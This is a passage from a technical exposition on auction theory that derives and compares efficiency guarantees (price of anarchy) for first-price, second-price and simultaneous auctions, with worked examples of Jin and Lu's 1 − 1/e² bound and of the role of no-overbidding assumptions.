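| 2012 | Syrgkanis and Tardos, by smoothness | at least 63.2% |
| 2014 | Hartline and colleagues, by an example | at most 86.9% |
| 2018 | Hoy and colleagues | at least 74.3% |
| 2022 | Jin and Lu | exactly 1 − 1/e², or 86.47% |

### How much a wrong winner must value the item

One way to prove the 63.2% bound is to credit any winner who does not have the highest value with a value no higher than her bid. Hoy and colleagues showed that when values are independent, we can credit her with a value above her bid.

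Suppose Alice has the highest value, v, and bids a, but loses to Bob, who has value w and bids b > a. Every other bidder is a rival to both of them. Let R(x) be the probability that all these others bid at most x, and let A(x) and B(x) be the same probabilities for Alice and for Bob. At equilibrium Alice prefers a to b and Bob prefers b to a:

(v − a)·B(a)·R(a) ≥ (v − b)·B(b)·R(b)

(w − b)·A(b)·R(b) ≥ (w − a)·A(a)·R(a).

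Multiply the two inequalities and the common rivals cancel. With correlated values they would not, because Alice and Bob would hold different beliefs about them. Now B(a) ≤ B(b) and A(b) ≤ 1. Since bids rise with values, A(a) is the probability q that Alice's value is no higher than the one she drew. What remains is

(v − a)·(w − b) ≥ q·(v − b)·(w − a).

Suppose v = 1, a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. Bob's value must be at least 0.4 (his bid) if q = 0, 0.475 if q = 0.5, 0.74 if q = 0.9, and 1 if q = 1. When q = 1, Alice never bids more than 0.3, so Bob's only reason to bid 0.4 instead of 0.3 is to beat the other bidders. Alice had the same reason to bid 0.4 but bid 0.3, so Bob must value the item at least as much as she does.

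Hoy and colleagues combine this with the familiar limit on how often rival bids can be low. For a bidder whose value sits at quantile q of her own distribution, the welfare of the sales she ought to win is at least a fraction

ℓ(q) = min over r of 1 − r(1 − q)·ln(1 + (1 − r)/((1 − q)r))

of her value, where r is the share of it that she keeps as utility. At q = 0 this is the minimum of 1 + r·ln r, which is 63.2% again. It rises to about 72% at the median, 88% at the 90th percentile and 100% at the top. Bidders at high quantiles are likelier to have the highest value and add more when they do, so the guarantee is at least the plain average of ℓ(q), which is 74.3%.

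The proof uses the worst-case r at each quantile separately and sets the losing bid to zero, its worst case. No single equilibrium attains all these worst cases at once, so the bound is not tight.

### An example built backwards

The 86.9% example of Hartline and colleagues has one strong bidder, whose value is always 1, and many weak bidders with identical value distributions. Hartline and colleagues chose the bids first and then looked for values that would justify them.

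Let the highest weak bid have distribution L(b) = 0.57/(1 − b) on the interval from 0 to 0.43. The strong bidder then earns (1 − b)·L(b) = 0.57 from every bid in that interval, so she is willing to randomize over it in any way. Let her bid at most b with probability H(b) = √(b/0.43). When there are very many weak bidders, the highest rival bid that each one faces has distribution H·L. By her first-order condition, a weak bidder bids b when her value is b(3 − b)/(1 + b), which runs from 0 to about 0.77.

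When a weak bidder wins at b, the auction wastes 1 minus her value, or (1 − b)²/(1 + b). Averaged over all sales, the waste is

(0.57/√0.43) · ∫ from 0 to 0.43 of √b/(1 + b) db ≈ 0.131.

The choice of H involves a trade-off. If the strong bidder bids high, she wins often and little welfare is lost. If she bids low, the weak bidders face less competition, so they would bid as they do only if their values were high, and little welfare is lost when one of them wins. Hartline and colleagues chose a square root and 0.57 by numerical experiment, without showing that either was the worst choice.

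### Why Jin and Lu started from the bids

A smoothness proof doesn't use independence, so it can't guarantee more than 63.2% efficiency. Hoy and colleagues used independence in an argument about bidders' deviations. Jin and Lu looked directly for the least efficient equilibrium instead of analyzing deviations.

Starting that search from values would mean solving for equilibria, which is seldom possible, but going from bids to values is easy. If bidders' values are independent, so are their bids, so one bid distribution per bidder describes the whole equilibrium.

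Let B_k(b) be the probability that bidder k bids at most b. Bidder i wins with a bid of b when all the others bid less, which happens with probability B_−i(b), the product of the other bidders' B_k(b). The derivative of her expected utility (v − b)·B_−i(b) is (v − φ_i(b))·B_−i′(b), where

φ_i(b) = b + 1/(Σ_{k≠i} B_k′(b)/B_k(b)).

So if she bids b, her value must be φ_i(b). For two bidders who each bid uniformly between 0 and 1/2, the formula gives φ(b) = b + b = 2b, which matches the rule of bidding half one's value.

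The map φ_i must also increase with b. Then a bidder's utility rises with her bid until φ_i(b) reaches her value and falls afterwards, so the bid is a best response. For an example where the map does not increase, suppose Bob bids below 0.5 a tenth of the time and between 0.5 and 1 the rest of the time, uniformly within each range. Alice's map gives a value of 1 for a bid just under 0.5 and about 0.56 for a bid just over it. With a value of 1 she would earn 0.05 by bidding 0.5 and about 0.14 by bidding 0.75, and no other value makes 0.5 her best bid either.

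Jin and Lu proved that in every equilibrium the maps increase over the whole range of winning bids, and that any bid distributions with such maps come from an equilibrium of some auction.

The maps can fail to determine a bidder's value only at the lowest winning bid, where she may place the same bid with positive probability while her value varies. At most one bidder can do this with values above that bid, and she must win all ties there. If there were two, whichever of them lost the tie would prefer to bid slightly more. Jin and Lu call this bidder the monopolist and record the distribution of her value at that bid separately. With this addition, the bids determine both equilibrium welfare and optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy can be found by minimizing over increasing maps, without solving for an equilibrium.

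### Eight reductions

Jin and Lu then transform an arbitrary equilibrium into one with a single strong bidder and a crowd of weak ones. The crowd is the limit of infinitely many bidders, each of whom almost never affects the outcome alone. Allowing crowds enlarges the set of auctions over which they minimize efficiency, so it can only lower the minimum. Ordinary auctions can approximate any auction with a crowd arbitrarily closely.

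1. Discretize turns each map into a step function with finitely many steps, after cutting off extremely high bids if necessary. With enough steps, the efficiency changes by less than any chosen error.
2. Translate subtracts the lowest winning bid from all bids and values. Equilibrium and optimal welfare fall by the same amount, which lowers their ratio. If they were 9 and 10 and the lowest winning bid was 5, they become 4 and 5.
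3. Layer re-sorts the maps at every bid, so that one bidder has the highest value throughout, another the next highest, and so on. Both kinds of welfare depend on which values go with each bid and not on whose they are, so neither changes.
4. Polarize moves the monopolist's value at a bid of zero to one end of its possible range. Raising this value adds to equilibrium welfare at a constant rate and to optimal welfare at a rate that never falls, so the ratio is lowest at one end or the other.
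5. Slice rules out the lower end. It adjusts the maps as well, and turns each auction in which the monopolist's value at zero is 0 into one in which it is as high as possible, without raising efficiency.
6. Collapse applies when one bidder has the same value at every bid and nobody has a higher one. It replaces all her rivals by a crowd whose highest bid has the same distribution. She faces the same competition as before, so optimal welfare and her own bids stay the same. But members of a crowd compete with one another as well as with her, so a lower value explains any given bid, and the auction wastes more when one of them wins.
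7. Halve looks at the first step in the top bidder's map. If every value after the step lies above every value before it, the auction splits into a low part and a high part, and Jin and Lu prove that at least one of the two is no more efficient than the whole.
8. Ascend-Descend handles the steps at which the values overlap. Either raising the part before the step to the level after it, or lowering the part after it to the level before, leaves efficiency no higher.

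Each use of Halve or Ascend-Descend removes at least one of the top bidder's steps. Discretize left finitely many steps, so repeating these reductions ends with a bidder whose value never changes, and Collapse then completes the reduction. The result has the same structure as the example of Hartline and colleagues, so their guess was right.

### The optimization that fixes the constant

Scale the strong bidder's value to 1, and let bids run from 0 to some λ. Her map must equal 1 at every bid, so b + L/L′ = 1, which forces L(b) = (1 − λ)/(1 − b). Only λ and her own bid distribution H remain to be chosen. The crowd's map is

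φ_L(b) = b + 1/(H′/H + 1/(1 − b)),

and the expected loss is the integral of (1 − φ_L)·H·L′, which simplifies to

(1 − λ) · ∫ from 0 to λ of H·H′/(H + (1 − b)·H′) db.

Jin and Lu find the worst H with the Euler–Lagrange equation, the standard tool for optimizing over functions. A change of variable reaches the same answer with less machinery. Let s = H/((1 − b)·H′) and integrate over H instead of b. The loss becomes

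(1 − λ) · ∫ s/(1 + s) dH, subject to ∫ (s/H) dH = ln(1/(1 − λ)).

The constraint requires the bid to reach λ by the time H reaches 1, and it works like a budget. Raising s by one unit at level H uses 1/H units of that budget and adds 1/(1 + s)² to the integral. In the worst case the ratio H/(1 + s)² must be constant, so 1 + s = r·√H for some constant r. Since s cannot be negative, this holds only where H is at least 1/r². The strong bidder therefore bids exactly 0 with probability 1/r².

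Working out the two integrals gives 1 − λ = r²·e^(2−2r) and a total loss of

(r − 1)²·e^(2−2r).

The loss is [(r − 1)·e^(−(r−1))]². It is 9.2% at r = 1.5, 13.5% at r = 2, 11.2% at r = 2.5 and 7.3% at r = 3. The maximum is 1/e², at r = 2, where the strong bidder bids 0 a quarter of the time.

### The worst case, checked

Put t = 2√H, which runs from 1 to 2. The whole equilibrium is then explicit:

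- the bid is b = 1 − t²·e^(2−2t);
- a weak bidder who makes this bid has value v = 1 − t·e^(2−2t);
- the strong bidder bids at most b with probability H = t²/4;
- the highest weak bid is at most b with probability L = (4/e²)/(1 − b).

| t | Bid b | Weak bidder's value v | H | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 54.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 39.1% | 57.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.172 | 0.448 | 56.3% | 65.4% |
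| 1.75 | 0.317 | 0.610 | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% |

The strong bidder earns (1 − b)·L(b) = 4/e², or about 0.541, from any bid b up to 0.459. A higher bid wins for certain but costs more, so randomizing according to H is a best response.

**The weak bidders.** The rate at which b changes with t is 2t(t − 1)·e^(2−2t). Using this,

H′/H = 1/((t − 1)·t²·e^(2−2t)) and L′/L = 1/(t²·e^(2−2t)).

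Their sum is 1/(t(t − 1)·e^(2−2t)), so the map gives

φ_L(b) = b + t(t − 1)·e^(2−2t) = 1 − t·e^(2−2t),

which is the value in the list. It increases with t, so every weak bidder is making her best bid. For example, a weak bidder with value 0.448 bids 0.172, beats everyone with probability H·L = 36.8% and earns 0.101 on average. Bidding 0.052 would earn her 0.088 and bidding 0.317 would earn 0.080.

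With probability ¼ · 54.1%, or 13.5%, everyone ties at a bid of 0. The strong bidder has to win these ties, since otherwise she would rather bid slightly more. The weak bidders who bid 0 have a value of 0, so they do not mind losing.

**The loss.** Optimal welfare is 1, since the strong bidder's value is always the highest. When a weak bidder wins at b, the auction loses 1 − v = t·e^(2−2t). The probability that the highest weak bid falls in a small interval at b while the strong bidder bids less is H·L′·db. Here L′ = (4/e²)/(1 − b)², so the product of the loss and this probability is

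t·e^(2−2t) · (t²/4) · 4e^(−2)/(t⁴·e^(4−4t)) · 2t(t − 1)·e^(2−2t) dt = 2e^(−2)·(t − 1) dt.

Everything else cancels. The integral of 2e^(−2)(t − 1) from 1 to 2 is e^(−2), so expected welfare is 1 − 1/e², or 0.8647.

A weak bidder wins about 33% of the time, and its value when it wins averages about 0.59. Of the total welfare, the strong bidder keeps 0.541, the seller receives 0.233 and the weak bidders together keep 0.090.

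The crowd matters more than one might expect. Keep the same bid distributions H and L, but let a fixed number of weak bidders produce L between them, and recompute their values from the maps. Each case is again an equilibrium:

| Number of weak bidders | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% |
| 2 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 86.9% |
| Limit | 86.5% |

A single weak bidder competes only with the strong one, so she bids far below her value, and her bid therefore implies a high value. With ten weak bidders, the auction's efficiency is already within half a percentage point of the limit.

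### Even the best equilibrium can be this bad

The worst-case auction has other equilibria, and some of them are fully efficient. In one of them, the strong bidder always bids 0.729, the highest value a weak bidder can have, and some weak bidder always bids the same and loses the tie. A weak bidder could then win only by bidding above her own value, and the strong bidder would lose the auction if she bid less.

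The example also has efficient equilibria, but Jin and Lu could remove them with a slight change. The price of stability, which counts only the best equilibrium for each prior, is therefore also 1 − 1/e². The same approach works for the twins example with correlated values, which also has fully efficient equilibria, so even the best Bayes-Nash equilibrium may achieve only 63.2% of the optimal welfare when values are correlated.

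Enlarging the set of equilibria can never make the best one less efficient. With a mediator, some equilibrium is always fully efficient.

| Equilibrium | Values | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Nash | Independent | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Bayes-Nash | Correlated | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Correlated | Independent | between 63.2% and 86.5% | 100% |
| Correlated | Correlated | 63.2% | 100% |
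| Coarse correlated | Either | 63.2% | 100% |

Jin and Lu listed the third row as unsolved in 2022. If bidders may not bid above their values, the best-equilibrium figures stay the same. The only worst-equilibrium figure that changes is the one for coarse equilibria with independent values, which then lies between 63.2% and 81.4%.

### What the exact answer costs in generality

The 86.5% guarantee holds under much narrower conditions than the 63.2% smoothness bound. The map φ_i recovers a bidder's value only if she makes exactly her best bid against rivals who bid independently of one another. Without independence, her chance of winning is no longer the product of her rivals' bid distributions. These conditions exclude correlated values, mediators and no-regret learners, all of which the smoothness bound covers.

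Smoothness bounds also apply to every approximate equilibrium, with a small loss in the guarantee. Jin and Lu prove only that some approximate equilibrium achieves 86.5% of the optimal welfare, so an analyst who sees bidders making small mistakes can't conclude that they are in that equilibrium.

The method also relies on having a single item. A bidder who competes for several items chooses a list of bids, so one bid no longer reveals one value. A smoothness proof carries over to many items almost unchanged, as a later section shows. The smoothness proof also fits on a page, while Jin and Lu's proof takes about ninety. They hope that the search over bid distributions will work for other auctions with independent values, but each new payment rule would need its own maps and reductions.

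Which bound an analyst can use depends on whether independence is credible in the market at hand. If bidders' values respond to a common signal, such as shared data about an advertising slot, only the 63.2% bound is certain to apply. Whether the bound stays close to 86.5% when values are nearly independent is a question for the comparison with particular markets.

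## Bounding second-price auctions by ruling out overbidding

A second-price auction for one item is efficient if everyone bids her value, but without further assumptions its worst equilibrium can lose almost everything.

### An equilibrium that wastes 99% of the value

Suppose Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 0.01. Bob bids 1 and Alice bids 0. Bob wins, pays Alice's bid of 0 and earns 0.01, the most he could earn. To win, Alice would have to outbid him and pay 1, so she would earn nothing. Neither can gain by changing bids, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium, which every broader equilibrium concept includes. Welfare is 0.01 when it could have been 1. Roughgarden and colleagues give the same example with an arbitrarily small value in place of 0.01, so no positive share of optimal welfare is guaranteed.

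Overbidding can make a second-price auction inefficient even when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. If ten bidders draw values independently and uniformly from [0,1], a first-price auction is efficient. In a second-price auction, however, one equilibrium has a designated bidder bid 1 whatever her value while the other nine bid 0. She always wins, at a price of 0, so expected welfare is her average value of 1/2, or 55% of the optimum of 10/11. If each value is instead 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, the same equilibrium achieves about 15% of the optimum.

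The first-price proof fails here because it relies on the seller's revenue to cancel the bid it subtracts. In the example, Bob's bid of 1 keeps Alice out, but the seller receives 0, so there is no revenue to cancel that bid.

Whatever deviations we choose, Alice cannot earn more than 0 against these bids, and Bob cannot earn more than 0.01. Since revenue is 0, the smoothness inequality therefore requires λ ≤ 0.01. Bob's value can be arbitrarily small, so the second-price auction is not (λ, μ)-smooth for any positive λ, however large μ is.

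### Subtracting bids instead of revenue

Syrgkanis and Tardos repair the method in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* by subtracting the most the winners could have paid. A bidder's willingness to pay, W_i(a), is the largest payment she could have owed for the same action and allocation, over all possible rival actions. In a first-price auction this is simply her payment. In a second-price auction it is 0 if she loses and her bid if she wins, because the highest rival bid could have been just below hers. Bob's willingness to pay in the example is 1, although he pays nothing.

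A mechanism is weakly (λ, μ_1, μ_2)-smooth if, for all valuations v and actions a, there are deviations a*_i with

Σ_i u_i(a*_i, a_−i; v_i) ≥ λ·Opt(v) − μ_1·R(a) − μ_2·Σ_i W_i(a).

In the second-price auction, suppose each bidder deviates to bidding her value. The bidder with the highest value then earns at least Opt(v) minus the highest of the original bids, and nobody earns less than 0. That highest original bid is the winner's willingness to pay, so the auction is weakly (1, 0, 1)-smooth.

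This inequality is useless until something limits the winning bids. The assumption that does so is no-overbidding. In its weakest form it says that, for each bidder,

E[W_i(a)] ≤ E[v_i(x_i(a))],

where x_i(a) is what she wins. Total willingness to pay is then at most welfare on average. Adding revenue to both sides of the equilibrium condition, as in the first-price proof, gives

E[SW] ≥ λ·E[Opt] + (1 − μ_1)·E[R] − μ_2·E[SW].

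If we handle the revenue term as we did for smooth mechanisms, every equilibrium without overbidding achieves at least

λ/(μ_2 + max(1, μ_1))

of optimal welfare, which is 1/2 for the second-price auction. For a single item the deviation depends only on the bidder's own value, so the bound also covers correlated values and no-regret learners who don't overbid.

The factor of 2 arises because the revenue we add no longer cancels the subtracted bids. That revenue may be zero, so we bound the bids by welfare instead, which makes welfare count twice on the left side.

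First-price auctions need no such assumption. Kroll and colleagues point out that when winners pay their bids, the condition holds at every equilibrium, because willingness to pay equals payment and no bidder pays more on average than her winnings are worth.

Some rules lie between the two auctions. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* analyses a hybrid in which the winner pays her own bid with probability γ and the second-highest bid otherwise. The bidder with the highest value deviates to the random first-price bid with probability γ and to her value otherwise, which yields a guarantee of

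(γ(1 − 1/e) + (1 − γ)²)/(1 + (1 − γ)²).

This bound is 50% at γ = 0 and 63.2% at γ = 1, but dips to about 45% near γ = 0.4. The dip may come from the proof rather than the auction, since the proof uses a deviation that has to work under two payment rules.

### What counts as overbidding

With one item, overbidding means bidding more than the item is worth. With several items the meaning is less obvious, and authors have used at least three definitions. Suppose a bidder values each of two items at 1 but gains nothing more from having both.

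| Version | Condition | Bids of 0.8 on each item |
|---|---|---|
| Per bundle | Her bids on any set of items total at most the value of that set | Not allowed, since 1.6 exceeds 1 |
| In every outcome | Her bids on the items she wins total at most their value | Allowed if she never wins both |
| On average | The expected total of her winning bids is at most the expected value of what she wins | Allowed even if she wins both 20% of the time and one item otherwise |

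In the last case, her winning bids average 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·1.6 = 0.96, just below her value of 1.

The per-bundle version describes a cautious bidder who guards against every combination of wins, even those that never happen. The every-outcome version assumes she knows which combinations can happen. The average version lets her overbid in some outcomes as long as she doesn't overbid on average. It excludes the fewest equilibria, so a bound proved under it covers the most.

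It also matters whether the assumption restricts the equilibria or the strategies. If bidders cannot overbid at all, a bidder may appear to be in equilibrium only because the rules forbid her best reply. Suppose the highest rival bids on the two items are 0.6 and 2, and each item is equally likely to be the cheap one. By bidding 0.7 on both, the bidder above always wins exactly the cheap item and earns 0.4. Under a per-bundle cap her bids may total only 1, so she can beat 0.6 on just one item, and she earns 0.2 on average. In a model with the cap, this would count as her best reply.

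For this reason Kroll and colleagues assume only that bidders don't overbid in equilibrium, and let them deviate to any bid. The drawback, which *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* acknowledges, is that an equilibrium that satisfies this assumption may not exist.

### Why one item loses nothing

For a single item, the guarantee improves from 1/2 to full efficiency if nobody ever bids above her value. Suppose Alice has the highest value, v, but loses to Bob. Bob's bid is at most his value, which is below v, so Alice could have bid v, won the item and made a profit. In every other situation, bidding v does at least as well as any other bid, whatever her rivals do. If such losses happened with positive probability, Alice would therefore gain on average by always bidding v, and the bids would not be an equilibrium. So the bidder with the highest value always wins. The argument also holds for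 coarse correlated equilibria and correlated private values, because Alice can bid her value without knowing anything about her rivals.

The smoothness proof misses this because it uses only the sum of the bidders' conditions. Suppose Alice's value is 1 and Bob's is 0.5, and Bob wins for free with a bid of 0.5. The summed inequality requires total utility of at least 1 minus the winning bid, which is 0.5, and Bob's utility alone meets it. But Alice's own condition fails, since she earns 0 and could earn 0.5 by outbidding Bob.

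Ruling out overbidding only on average is enough for full efficiency when values are known. If Alice has the higher value v, Bob can beat her in equilibrium only with bids of at least v, since she would otherwise deviate, and such bids exceed his value every time he wins. The average condition is too weak when values are private and the average also runs over them. Let Alice's value always be 1, and let Bob's be 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Bob always bids 1 and Alice bids 0. Bob's average winning bid and the average value of what he wins are both 1, so he does not overbid on average. Alice could win only by paying 1, so this is an equilibrium. Expected welfare is 1, while the optimum is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Making Bob's high value rarer and larger, with his average value still 1, brings the ratio of welfare to the optimum as close to 1/2 as we like.

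### Two items, and half the welfare gone

With two items, even the strictest version of no-overbidding allows equilibria that achieve only half of the optimal welfare. Suppose Alice and Bob each want only one of two items, a lamp or a rug. Alice values the lamp at 2 and the rug at 1, and Bob values the rug at 2 and the lamp at 1. The items are sold in simultaneous second-price auctions. Each bidder bids 1 on the item they like less and 0 on the other, so Alice wins the rug, Bob wins the lamp, and both pay nothing.

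Alice cannot do better:

| Alice's bids | What she wins | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the rug, 0 on the lamp | The rug | 0 | 1 |
| More than 1 on the lamp, 0 on the rug | The lamp, and perhaps a tie for the rug | 1 | 1 |
| More than 1 on the lamp, 1 on the rug | Both | 1 | 1 |
| 0 on both | At most the rug | 0 | At most 1 |

The same holds for Bob by symmetry. Welfare is 2, and it would be 4 if they swapped items. Each bidder's bids total 1. Alice values every set containing the rug at no less than 1, as Bob does every set containing the lamp, so the example satisfies every version of the no-overbidding assumption.

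Every inequality in the proof of the bound holds with equality here. Each bidder would earn 2 − 1 = 1 by bidding 2 on their preferred item, and these earnings total 2, which is the optimum of 4 minus the winning bids of 2. The winning bids equal welfare, and the seller receives nothing. Each bidder is both a winner and a displaced bidder, so summing the inequalities no longer hides either bidder's incentive to deviate.

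The example also works when the bidders strictly prefer not to switch. If the less-preferred items are worth 1.01 and each bidder bids 1.01 on theirs, a bidder who switched would earn 0.99 instead of 1.01, and welfare is 2.02 out of a possible 4. Alice's bid on the rug keeps Bob away from it, and she pays nothing because nobody else bids on it. In a first-price auction she would have to pay her bid, so she would lower it.

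### Simultaneous auctions with more general valuations

Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira (2008) began the work on simultaneous second-price auctions in *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions*. They proved the guarantee of 1/2 for independent private values when valuations are XOS, meaning that a bundle's value is the highest total it gets from any of several lists of item values, and gave a matching example. Roughgarden and colleagues credit them with the idea of letting a bidder draw imaginary values for her rivals.

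*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* derives the same 1/2 bound from weak smoothness, using a theorem that extends bounds from one auction to many. The derivation requires the no-overbidding condition to hold only on average. The paper also proves a 1/2 bound for sequential second-price auctions in which each bidder wants a single item. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011) proved a 1/2 bound for pure equilibria with subadditive valuations, where a bundle is worth no more than the sum of its parts.

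Kroll and colleagues have now proved that the 1/2 bound holds for coarse correlated equilibria under all monotone valuations. In these valuations, extra items never reduce a bundle's value, but items may be worthless apart, like a left and a right shoe. The proof assumes that values are known and that no bidder overbids on average.

With such valuations, "bid your value" has no clear meaning, because a single item has no value of its own. Kroll and colleagues let the bidder bid enormously high instead. Let S be the bundle of m items that she would receive in the best allocation, and let r_j be the average of the highest rival bid on item j. She picks a small ε and bids

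m·r_j/ε

on each item in S, and 0 on everything else. (If r_j is 0, any positive bid will do.) Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches K times its average with probability at most 1/K. So the highest rival bid on item j reaches hers with probability at most ε/m, and the chance that she misses any item in S is at most ε. She pays only the rival bids, however high her own, so

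E[u_i] ≥ (1 − ε)·v_i(S) − Σ_{j in S} r_j.

For example, suppose S has two items, the highest rival bid on each averages 1, and ε is 1%. The bidder bids 200 on each item, wins both at least 99% of the time, and pays at most 2 on average. In a first-price auction, the same bids would make her pay 400 whenever she won both.

As with first-price auctions of many items, summing over bidders counts each r_j at most once. The highest rival bid is never above the winning bid, so the r_j add up to at most the average total of the winning bids. As ε goes to 0, this gives the weak smoothness inequality with constants (1, 0, 1) and the guarantee of 1/2. The deviation depends only on how rivals bid on average, so the proof covers coarse correlated equilibria.

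This proof works only if bidders can deviate by overbidding. Roughgarden and colleagues note that Bhawalkar and Roughgarden's bound of 1/2 for subadditive valuations fails for mixed equilibria. This seems to contradict the new theorem, but Kroll and colleagues list Bhawalkar and Roughgarden's work among the papers that restrict the strategies themselves, so a bidder there could not deviate to 200.

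If items can be complements, no simple auction guarantees a constant share of optimal welfare at every equilibrium. This general impossibility result is compatible with the theorem because a market may have no equilibrium without overbidding. Suppose Alice values two adjacent seats at 1 as a pair and at nothing singly, while Bob wants either seat and values it at 0.75.

- If Alice wins both seats without overbidding, her bid on one of them is at most 0.5, and Bob would outbid her there.
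- If Bob wins one seat or both, his winning bids total at most 0.75. If Alice wins the other seat, she must have bid 0 on it, so Bob did too. Either way, she could buy the pair for at most 0.75.

So no pure equilibrium satisfies the assumption. In one fully efficient equilibrium that violates it, Alice bids 1 on each seat, Bob bids 0, and she wins both for free.

### Is it reasonable to assume that nobody overbids?

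There is a good case for ruling out overbidding in a single-item auction, because bidding one's value weakly dominates bidding more. Roughgarden and colleagues say the same can be proved for two other common formats, the generalized second-price auction for advertising slots and the uniform price auction for identical units. It does not hold for simultaneous second-price auctions. In the example with rival bids of 0.6 and 2, every best reply has bids totalling more than 1.2, although the bidder values the items at only 1.

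Ruling out strategies that are never better than another is therefore not enough. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* cites equilibria with overbidding that pass this test but lose more than any constant share of welfare, even when each bidder wants only one item. Bidders who expect to meet again also have reasons to overbid. The same work cites Goeree's finding that bids in a second-price auction become signals when bidders consider later opportunities.

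Laboratory evidence also conflicts with the no-overbidding assumption. In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) found that most bids in their second-price experiments exceeded the bidder's value. Bidders make this mistake easily and have trouble unlearning it, since a slightly high bid raises the chance of winning and usually costs nothing.

One reply is that the guarantee weakens only gradually. Suppose winning bids average at most c times the value of what the winners receive. The proof then gives E[SW] ≥ E[Opt] − c·E[SW], so expected welfare is at least 1/(1 + c) of the optimum. This guarantee is about 48% when bids are 10% above value and 33% when they are twice the value. In the opening example with Bob, c is 100, so the formula gives 0.99%, while the actual efficiency is 1%.

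A second reply is that laboratory behaviour is very different from the bad equilibria, in which one bidder bids far above her value while a stronger rival bids almost nothing. When everyone bids somewhat too high, the item still tends to go to a bidder with a high value. The experiments are therefore evidence against no-overbidding as a literal description of behaviour, but they give little reason to expect an efficiency loss of 99%.

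### Ruling out underbidding

The opening example depends on Alice bidding 0 for an item worth 1 to her. If all bidders bid at least their own value, a single-item auction is efficient even when some overbid. To beat Alice, Bob would have to pay at least her value, which is more than his own, so he would rather lose.

Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, extend the idea to many items. They assume that a bidder's bid on each item is at least what the item would add to the rest of what she wins. Suppose values are known, bids are fixed and marginal values fall as a bundle grows. For each item that a bidder should have won in the best allocation but didn't, the price is at least her bid, and so at least what the item would have added to her bundle. Together these additions are worth at least the value of her best bundle minus the value of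 her actual one. Summing over bidders gives

R ≥ Opt − SW.

If revenue is at least Opt − SW, then welfare SW is at least 1/2 of the optimum Opt, because revenue is at most welfare. This bound holds even if bidders overbid. If they do not overbid, their utilities also total at least Opt − SW. Welfare is the sum of utilities and revenue, so adding the two inequalities gives SW ≥ 2·(Opt − SW), and welfare is at least 2/3 of the optimum.

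The equilibrium with the lamp and the rug violates the assumption, because trading the rug for the lamp would be worth 1 to Alice but she bids 0 on the lamp. A milder version shows that 2/3 is exact. Each bidder values the preferred item at 3 and the other at 2, and bids 1 on the preferred item and 2 on the other. Each wins the item they like less at a price of 1 and earns 1. Switching would mean paying 2 for an item worth 3, which also earns 1, and winning both would earn 0. Welfare is 4 out of a possible 6.

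Kagel and Levin's subjects seldom bid below their values, which fits the no-underbidding assumption better than the no-overbidding one. Assuming no underbidding is harder to defend when bids vary and there are several items, because the value an item adds depends on what else the bidder wins, and she has to bid before she knows that.

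## Combining single-item auctions into a bound for many items

A seller with 30 different items could ask each bidder to bid on every possible bundle, but there are more than a billion bundles. Sellers often run simultaneous auctions instead, one for each item, so that each bidder submits only 30 bids. This makes bidding harder, because an item's value to a bidder may depend on what else she wins. For first-price auctions, the 63.2% guarantee still holds as long as the items are not complements, and most of the proof repeats the single-item argument.

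### When each bidder wants one item

Suppose that bidders are unit-demand and know one another's values. If a bidder wins several items, only the one she values most counts. Fix an allocation with the highest total value and call the item that bidder i receives in it her target, j*. Roughgarden and colleagues let her deviate by bidding half her value on the target and 0 on everything else. As with a single item,

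u_i(b*_i, b_−i; v_i) ≥ ½·v_i(j*) − p_j*(b),

where p_j(b) is the price of item j under the original bids. A bidder without a target bids 0 everywhere and earns at least 0. No two bidders share a target, so adding up the inequalities subtracts each price at most once:

Σ_i u_i(b*_i, b_−i; v_i) ≥ ½·Opt(v) − Σ_j p_j(b).

The prices add up to the revenue, so the combined auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth. If each bidder instead draws her bid on the target from the density 1/(v − b), the auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth. Neither deviation depends on the other bids, so the bound holds for mixed and coarse correlated equilibria.

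If every bid is fixed, a bidder can do better by bidding just above the current price of her target, and the same sum then gives full efficiency. Bikhchandani showed in 1999 that this works for any valuations, even with complements, because a bidder can buy the whole bundle she receives in the best allocation for slightly more than current prices. But in second-price auctions, a pure equilibrium can lose half the welfare, as in the example of the lamp and the rug.

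### The composition theorem

Syrgkanis and Tardos extended the argument to mechanisms that run at the same time in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*. If each mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth and every bidder's valuation is XOS across them, then the combined mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth with the same λ and μ, however many mechanisms there are.

A bidder who would pay 10 for either of two paintings and 16 for both has an XOS valuation with the lists (10, 6) and (6, 10). Her value for a bundle is the larger of the two lists' totals for the items in it. A unit-demand bidder has one list per item, with her value for that item and zeros elsewhere. If marginal values fall as a bundle grows, there is one list for each order in which the items can be added, giving the amount each item adds to the bidder's value.

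For single-item auctions, the proof goes as follows:

1. Fix the best allocation. For each bidder, choose the list that gives the full value of her bundle in it, and write v*_ij for its entries.
2. In each auction j, let every bidder deviate as if this were the only auction and v*_ij were her value. Measured by these values, the deviations earn at least λ times the listed value of item j to its recipient in the best allocation, minus μ times the revenue of auction j.
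3. No list overstates what a bundle is worth, so the bidders' true utilities are at least as high as the listed ones.
4. Add up the auctions. The chosen lists are exact at the best allocation, so the total is at least λ·Opt(v) − μ·R(b).

Suppose the efficient allocation gives both paintings to the bidder, and the proof uses the list (10, 6), with 10 for the first painting and 6 for the second. She draws a bid between 0 and 6.32 for the first and between 0 and 3.79 for the second. If she wins only the second, the proof counts its value as 6, although it is worth 10 to her on its own.

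The auctions can have different formats. First-price and all-pay auctions are both (1/2, 1)-smooth, so a market that mixes them achieves at least half the optimal welfare. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* extends the theorem to auctions with minimum prices and to software that bids for advertisers.

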